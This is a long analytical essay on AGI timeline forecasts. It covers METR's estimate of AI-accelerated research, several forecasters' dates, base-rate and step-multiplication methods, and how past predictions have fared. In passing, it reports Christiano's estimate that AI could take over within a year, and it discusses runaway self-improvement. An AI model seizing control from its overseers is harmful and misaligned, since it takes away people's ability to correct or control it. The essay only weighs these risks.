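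The policy counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, so the company could meet the threshold before AI had doubled its pace.

### Faster workers and faster progress

A company whose researchers work twice as fast doesn't progress twice as fast. Cotra explains that progress comes partly from training models with more computing power and partly from finding methods that get more out of the same computing power.

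Suppose each source used to contribute half of the growth. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate and overall progress still doubles, methods must improve three times as fast, because (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Finding better methods takes computing power as well, to test ideas. A common simple assumption in economics is that progress on methods is proportional to

√(research labour × computing power for experiments)

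If computing power for experiments follows its previous trend, labour has to become nine times as productive to triple the rate of progress on methods. The same two-step calculation gives the effect of smaller gains in labour productivity.

| Speed of researchers | Progress on methods | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |

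Cotra first estimates a roughly 4- to 9-fold increase in labour, then raises the estimate to about 10-fold because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. If METR is right, AI must already be helping Anthropic's researchers a great deal. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold.

Such reports are weak evidence. In a randomised trial with the AI tools of early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

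Output figures have problems too. Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding is half of research and AI does nothing for the other half, then by a similar square-root formula a researcher would be about 2.8 times as productive, and overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Models also tend to write longer code than people do, and researchers now ask for programs they would not have thought worth writing by hand. But models also help with reading, planning and analysis. The code figures on their own fit the bottom of METR's range better than the middle.

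The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating tasks will produce any sudden change. He was responding to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of the company's research AI performs. The highest level of automation on its chart was still at 0%. Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people to keep the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. He points out that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and ship new versions only moderately faster.

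This is a good reason not to extend the trend in automated tasks to 100% and conclude that people will be unnecessary. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate, which measures how fast the models improved, regardless of whether people or AI did the work. The comparison with software teams also depends on models remaining unable to do the work between tasks, and they have been taking on longer and vaguer assignments.

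### The AI Futures Project's forecast

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) uses METR's findings to revise the forecast dates of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*. The main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which a company has reached when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human team without AI.

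They infer from METR's figures that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) That is five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027. They then use several methods to estimate when SAR will arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in models' research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
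| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of software improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the project's full model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

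Two of the methods each give two dates because their results depend on an assumption. The research taste dates differ in whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the model's parameters. The ECI dates differ in whether the calculation trusts the staff's reports or assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements can sustain an intelligence explosion without more chips. The February date moves later if the runs must also match an acceleration of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

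The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods start from METR's estimate and two rely on Anthropic's reports about itself. A single error could therefore move most of the dates together. The forecasters could answer that the straight-line methods are conservative in one respect, because they leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research.

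The update's authors all now expect SAR in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such a system would meet all three definitions of AGI discussed earlier, except that Open Philanthropy's also includes physical work.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier model did badly. Less than three months before, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. They tried to find out why the model did so badly but reached no firm conclusion.

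When a report describes something that was very unlikely under a model, either the report or the model may be wrong. If we start with a 4% chance that the acceleration is real, and consider METR's findings twenty times as likely if it is real as if it isn't, the chance rises only to about 45%. Accepting the 1.7 figure outright requires either great trust in METR's judgment of hidden evidence or little trust in the old model beforehand. Having little trust in the model is reasonable, since many of its parts were uncertain, but that is also a reason to be careful with the February date, which comes from the same model.

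Mowshowitz, who was already expecting rapid progress, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He worries that some people have started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility.

### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano gave a similar forecast that month. He heads the Alignment Research Center, used to lead AI safety at a US government institute, and helped invent the method of training models on human feedback. He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. By superintelligence he meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling.

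The forecast assumes that development continues on its current path and nobody slows it down. Christiano also put the risk that AI takes over within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He thought the risk would be well above 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions that slowed them significantly. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

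Christiano's experience makes his forecast worth taking seriously, but the forecast isn't independent confirmation of the AI Futures dates. Both forecasts came within two weeks of METR's report, and both depend heavily on the idea that faster AI research will lead to still faster AI research. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three, which means he thinks it is unlikely, but even that chance is enough to make the risk urgent.

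### Computing power and slow experiments

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI may be speeding up research but doubts that this will lead to runaway progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of chips and data, and each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

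Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu set out the main objection in an April 2025 interview with Patel, soon after co-founding the company Mechanize. They argued that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Past improvements in software came while computing power was also growing very fast, so we can't tell from the record how much researchers would achieve if their computing power stayed fixed.

The strength of this objection depends on how much clever researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four of thinking and coding and six of waiting for results. If the experiments can't be shortened, infinitely fast researchers would still need six weeks, so the project would speed up by a factor of at most about 1.7. The square-root formula has no such limit, because it assumes that better researchers can always get more from each experiment.

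The truth is probably between the two. Claude Opus 5.5's results in TasteVal show that better choices can save computing power, though the problems there were small. Some methods that work in small experiments fail in large models, and a developer may have to train a large model to find out.

Karthik Tadepalli raises a different problem with computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* computing power as the explanation, but if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress on methods is proportional to

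labour^0.55 × experiment computing power^0.45

If computing power and labour grow by the same factor, computing power accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and labour for 55%. METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. Applying the same split to that 80% would attribute 44% of the acceleration to AI's own labour. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is less than half.

This doesn't mean that progress has been slower than METR estimated. But if extra chips caused much of the acceleration, Anthropic can't repeat it every year without a growing supply of them. A company can copy an AI that does research almost for free, but it has to buy or rent chips. AI companies are spending enormous sums on chips, though, so the supply may not limit them for some years.

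*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) models these feedback loops more generally. In one such loop, better AI raises research output, and more research output makes AI better. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop shows roughly how much of an improvement comes back as further improvement. If the product is 0.5, a 10% gain brings another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of about 20%. If the product is above 1, each gain is larger than the last.

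In September, Wu roughly calculated from existing data that the loops were not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, but seemed to be getting stronger. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, March 2026) likewise argued that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a sudden take-off. Both predate METR's assessment. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding too.

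Wu also distinguishes narrow abilities, such as scoring well on AI research benchmarks, from broad ones useful across the economy. This may be the most important qualification to METR's result, which covers only well-specified tasks. The slow rise in reliable task lengths inside OpenAI suggests that narrow and broad abilities can improve at different rates. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled, which is a fair question even though sales depend on many things besides capability.

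Narrow progress may be enough to keep AI research accelerating for a while, because so much of the work can be scored. It would not be enough for AGI unless the resulting systems also learned things that nobody can score quickly. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to solve this problem too, by finding methods that let models learn quickly from all sorts of experience. Erdil's lower estimate makes it more plausible that this would take years.

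Patel had planned their conversation as a debate, but the two agreed on much more than he expected. They did not think their probabilities differed very much, and both thought either one called for serious planning. Erdil is one of the better-known sceptics of an intelligence explosion, yet even a 10% chance within three years is hard to call remote.

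## Who expects AGI when, and how past forecasts have fared

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, more than a decade later than the dates Kokotajlo now gives, although both follow AI research closely. Other forecasters differ even more.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe a larger change at Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. Users once thought AGI was about 50 years away, and by 2025 they thought it was about five. (Language models drafted this review for the research organisation RAND, and people checked it.)

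| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | When asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues (AI Futures Project) | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
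| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | November 2026 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus users | Passing a fixed list of tests, in one version with a robot | About 2030 | 2025 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 2026 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Beating the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 | April and May 2026 |
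| AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2023 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Same as the superforecasters | 2050, if before 2100 | April and May 2026 |
| AI researchers | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 | 2023 |

Most of the early dates come from people who published after METR's report on Anthropic. The panel answered months before that report and before OpenAI's main mathematical results, and the researchers answered three years ago. Nobody knows what either group would say today. But people who publicly revise a forecast within two weeks of a report probably already expected fast progress, so the November dates aren't a fair sample of informed opinion either.

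Each date also stands for a wide range. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI comes before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. Together, these figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, thirteen years from now, so the panel's forecasts don't show that AGI is remote.

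Definitions explain part of the disagreement, but Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different dates. They also report that rewording a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. The researchers' median moved by a similar amount between 2022 and 2023, from 2060 to 2047. That was probably a real change of mind, because the two surveys used very similar questions and ChatGPT came out between them. Still, the effect of wording suggests that people don't hold their dates very firmly.

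Sceptics have often cited another survey, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about method, so a respondent could say "unlikely" and still expect a new idea to produce AGI by 2035. The result is also harder to interpret now, because developers have since put much of their effort into reinforcement learning on long tasks, which was new at the time, and it's unclear whether the respondents would have counted that as a current approach.

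### Milestones that came early

In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

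One such miss could be bad luck. Forecasts of scores on FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days, give a better idea of what went wrong. In late 2024, when the best models solved 2% of the problems, an online survey asked people to predict the top score at the end of 2025. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% within weeks, which was already above the median of the early predictions. People who answered after that predicted much higher scores.

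The survey's median forecasts were fairly accurate. The first three rows below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and the last comes from Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
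| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 88% | 81% |

People who fill in an online survey about AI benchmarks probably follow the field closely. The Forecasting Research Institute's broader panel did worse than they did. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes joining the panel in August 2025 and predicting that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel was less optimistic, but models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

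The panel's forecast of time horizons began to look too low even sooner. In the poll that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the poll closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Todd gives two reasons for underestimating progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also misjudged how scores grow. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4% in one period, the same growth rate will double it again to 8% in the next, not add another two points to reach 6%.

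Cotra made a similar mistake with more recent information. On 14 January 2026, she published forecasts for the year, and by February she thought the ones about software engineering were much too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, 2026).

The largest error was in forecasts about famous mathematical problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey question about when AI would solve a long-unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind. Their median answer was about 2054, or 29 years away, according to Todd. OpenAI published its computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months later, in September 2026. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in the 2023 survey had estimated 27 years, or about 2050, so the forecast date moved later during a year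 in which models were improving.

More recent forecasts were better, but still not good. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the breakthrough in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

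### Dates that passed without the event

Older forecasts, by contrast, tended to be too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous catalogue, includes several such forecasts by leading researchers. In 1965, Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970, Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, and in 1988, Hans Moravec expected humanlike computers by around 2010.

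A sceptic can fairly say that AI researchers have been predicting AGI too early for sixty years. We can't learn how often experts are wrong from a list of failed forecasts, because it leaves out the successful ones, but Moravec's mistake is worth remembering. He extrapolated a real exponential trend in computing power, which largely continued, but he misjudged what that computing power would be enough for.

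Company leaders have also missed dates. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and judged only one correct, the Olympiad gold medal. It counted these four as wrong:

- Geoffrey Hinton's, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021;
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
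- Sam Altman's, that agents would join the workforce in 2025;
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.

The four forecasts missed by very different amounts. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, so Amodei was roughly a year early, while hospitals still employ radiologists ten years after Hinton's remark. Todd concludes that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and eighteen. That seems about right for coding and mathematics, but allowing for such delays would not have made Hinton's or Musk's forecasts correct.

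In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, a date that has not yet passed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's description of such AI, which includes matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Models may already meet that standard in mathematics, but their results on open-ended research make it doubtful that they will meet it across most disciplines within a few months.

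AI has also had no large effect on economic output or employment so far, as most forecasters expected. But they underestimated AI companies' sales. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July, according to Todd. Even $100 billion is less than a thousandth of world output, so a forecaster could be badly wrong about sales and still be right about the economy.

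So not everything about AI arrives sooner than people expect. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* also found in 2023 that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, but not on other measures such as computing power and counts of publications.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made many predictions specific enough to grade. In its scenario, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the first set of predictions, comparing the actual speed of change with the predicted speed for each number. Overall, progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, something the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three.

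AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The time horizon rose almost exactly as fast as the group's model had implied, but only 66% as fast as the curve on the graph the group published, which contained an error.

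The total depends on how one combines the numbers. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the separate predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the category figures were more informative. They raised the overall figure to about 75% after more data came in, and by August the group's range was 70% to 90%.

A critic at the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and on that measure the authors estimated actual progress at only 17% of what they had predicted. This was a strong objection in February, because a scenario about runaway research can't be on track if AI is hardly helping with research. One of the authors replied that revenue, which reflects real use, had since overtaken the prediction.

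METR's November report weakened the objection. The AI Futures Project infers from it that AI's contribution to the pace of progress is five months ahead of the scenario. If that is right, the part of the forecast that looked least accurate in February looked the most accurate by November. But the inference relies on METR's reading of evidence that Anthropic has kept private, so outsiders can't check it as they can a SWE-bench score.

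The scenario did worse on politics and public opinion. It predicted that by mid-2026 China's government would be merging the country's AI projects and giving them priority, but its writers have seen no sign of this. It also predicted much more public attention to AI than surveys show. These errors hardly affect the forecast date of AGI, but they would matter to anyone using the scenario to plan a response.

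### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but their medians were somewhat later. They added a note explaining this in November 2025, after many readers had taken the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. If, for example, 2027 has a 20% chance and every other year has less, then 2027 is the most likely year, but AGI will probably not arrive in it.

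At the launch of AI 2027, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 and that other team members had later medians. It suggested that readers could think of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

The dates moved later during 2025. FutureSearch, which contributed to the original forecast, quotes Kokotajlo attributing the change to "improved timelines models & slightly slower than expected progress in general". Others had also allowed for faster progress than they saw. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of less than four hours.

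In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model that forecast fully automated coding about three years later than its previous model had, mostly because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Some news reports presented this as a retreat from a confident prediction of AGI in 2027. The group published a correction the following January. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises the correction's main point, that the group was never confident about 2027.

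The dates then moved earlier again. In the table, an automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The 2025 milestone, the superhuman coder, was similar but slightly more demanding.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Start of an intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
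| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. They had thought that horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, but new results persuaded them that the doubling time was 4 to 4.5 months. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

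In their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. They illustrate the second with a simple calculation in which u is the speed-up (u = 1 means no help) and u − 1 doubles every five months. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2 at the time and would have to reach 20 for an automated coder. That means u − 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

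The forecast date depends heavily on the initial speed-up, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low, and Anthropic's staff reported about 4. With the same doubling time, starting at 1.2 gives May 2029 and starting at 4 gives autumn 2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date, and took this as some reason for more confidence. Less than three months later, the whole team expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, to arrive in 2027. Lifland's expected date had therefore become at least two years earlier since August. Lifland's August range was already very wide, with a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

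Forecasters should change their forecasts when evidence arrives, and these changes went in both directions. But the medians of the people who have probably worked hardest on the question moved by two years or more within a year, so a plan that depends on any one of them is fragile. Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, AGI arriving later than forecast won't show that the forecast was wrong.

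### The biological anchors forecast

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, the best-known careful forecast of the early 2020s, was more open about its inputs than most, but it still went wrong. It estimated when a developer could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report became known as "biological anchors" because it used biology to estimate how much computation the training would need.

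The lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second for about 10⁹ seconds, or roughly thirty years). The highest was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how much training a neural network of about the brain's capacity would need. She then projected how fast better algorithms would reduce this requirement, how fast computing would get cheaper and how fast spending would grow, which gave a median forecast of about 2050.

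Most of the error in Cotra's forecast came from its assumption about algorithmic progress, though critics concentrated on the anchors, which differ by seventeen powers of ten. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that for language models this requirement had halved about every eight months.

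A simplified calculation gives an idea of the effect. Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, spending doubles every 2 years, and the efficiency of algorithms doubles every 2.5 years. Together these give

0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.3 doublings a year

or 39 doublings between 2020 and 2050. If the efficiency of algorithms doubles every eight months instead, the total is

0.4 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.4 doublings a year

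and the same 39 doublings take about 16 years. One changed input moves the date from 2050 to 2036.

Cotra moved the median to 2040 in 2022. The corrected calculation may also be wrong, because it still assumes that training on this scale would be enough, which nobody has tested. A forecaster who relies on a model of this type should check its growth rates at least as carefully as its philosophical assumptions, since a small error in a growth rate compounds over thirty years.

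### From benchmark forecasts to a date for AGI

Forecasters can learn from their mistakes about benchmarks because the results arrive within a year or two. They have had no such practice with AGI, where we can score only the predicted dates that have already passed. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

To predict the date of AGI from benchmarks, a forecaster has to predict how fast scores will rise and decide what scores an AGI would have. A forecaster's record on benchmarks tests only the first. In 1958, Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997. Someone who had predicted 1997 would still have had no idea when AGI would come, because the winning machine could only play chess. Today's models are far more general, but the problem remains. Models had almost finished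 FrontierMath by September 2026, but in November none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task.

Forecasters' success at predicting benchmark scores should count for more when the milestone resembles a benchmark. AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments that a program can score, so these forecasters deserve some trust about when AI will automate it. They have less of an advantage in predicting when AI will outperform good managers and lawyers.

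A poor record matters too, but how much depends on why a forecaster chose a late date. Some experts who said 2050 may have expected slow progress on mathematics and coding. If so, they were wrong and should now give an earlier date. Others may have doubted that models would acquire judgment or lasting memory, and the benchmark results give them much less reason to change their minds. Murphy and colleagues have 1.7 million words of explanations from their panel, so they could check which reason was more common, and whether the panellists who predicted the benchmarks best also expect AGI sooner.

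## What can justify confidence in an early or late date

Nobody has a record of correctly predicting when AGI will arrive, so only the reasons for a date can justify confidence in it. Some people give reasons that require no knowledge of how language models work.

### Base rates

One approach is to set current technology aside and ask how long ambitious research projects usually take. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who has heard only how much effort goes into the field and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson then asks what probability this person should assign to AGI arriving in the years ahead.

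Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that might produce AGI. If p is the chance of success in the first year, the chance for the next year after t years of failure is

1 / (1/p + t)

Davidson's preferred value of p is 1/300. By 2026 there have been 70 years of failure, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/370, or about 0.27%. The chance of ten more failures is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 369/379. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/379, or about 2.6%.

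The estimate depends heavily on p. A rule from the mathematician Laplace sets p at 1/2, which would have meant a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research. Davidson instead looked at comparable cases. Eleven technologies that scientific fields set out to build took a median of 75 years, and mathematicians settle about one in 170 notable open conjectures each year. Davidson considers all such comparisons weak and would accept any value of p from 1/1000 to 1/100.

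| Chance of AGI in the first year (p) | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% |

In this model, the seventy years of unfulfilled promises of AGI that sceptics often cite are weak evidence for a late date. If p, the starting yearly chance, is 1/300, those failures lower it by less than a fifth, because anyone who started with such a low chance would have expected them. A forecaster who gives a much lower figure today must have thought AGI extraordinarily hard before anybody had tried to build it.

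The result also depends on what we count as a trial. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when each trial was a year, 8% when it was a 1% increase in all the AI research ever done, and 15% when it was a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. For example, suppose that the research of the past 70 years counts as 70 trials, and that the next ten years will contain as much research as the past 70. Those ten years then contain 70 trials instead of 10, and the chance of AGI rises from 2.6% to 16%.

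Neither counting years nor counting researchers is obviously right, because progress depends on research rather than time alone, and doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the number of ideas. Growth in computing power has also been hard to predict. Davidson cautiously assumed that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

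A critic quoted in *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that there is no clear-cut "first trial" and calls the whole method useless. That seems too harsh, because Davidson chooses p to fit the chance of success over decades, so whether a trial lasts a month or a year makes no difference. But the critic has a point about the choice between counting years and counting computing power, which choosing p this way doesn't settle.

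Other ways of counting give much earlier dates. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests that we should expect to be typical of the people who have wondered when AGI will come. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, about half of them live within one doubling time of its arrival. But people could have reasoned this way whenever interest was growing, and each time they would have concluded that AGI was one doubling away.

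Base rates can therefore support a starting probability of between 1% and 20% for AGI in the next ten years. In 2026, they can't justify confidence in a particular date, because they leave out the evidence about what current systems can do. Davidson acknowledges this and says that some people consider that evidence the most important we have.

### Multiplying the steps

Another approach is to list everything that has to happen before AGI arrives and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this for the Open Philanthropy contest in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded.

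| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies make good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
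| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps produces a low number even when each estimate is optimistic. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have an 11% chance of all succeeding (0.8¹⁰). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Someone who expects AGI soon could use the same method to list ten obstacles that must all hold to prevent AGI until 2043, give each an 80% chance of holding, and conclude that AGI is 89% likely by then.

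The calculation is fair only if every step is necessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require AGIs to learn faster than people because many skills take years of practice, and twenty years leaves little time for that. But a system might do a job well enough from general knowledge, or a developer might train one copy slowly and then duplicate it. Automated AI researchers could also solve several of the problems at once.

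Multiplying the chances of separate steps can also give too low a figure when the steps depend on a common cause. Suppose AGI is either easier than we think, and each of ten steps has a 99% chance, or harder, and each has a 61% chance. If the two cases are equally likely, each step taken alone has an 80% chance. Multiplying those chances gives about 11% for all ten steps, but the correct figure is about 46%, because success at the early steps is a sign that AGI is easy.

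Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were aware of both problems and believed they had avoided them. For example, they assumed that companies would build chip factories much faster in a world on its way to AGI, and that the risk of war would also be higher there. Still, it is hard to estimate the probability of the tenth step while imagining that nine uncertain things have already happened. The discount for war should also be smaller the sooner the other steps succeed, because a war in 2040 can't delay an AGI that arrived in 2032.

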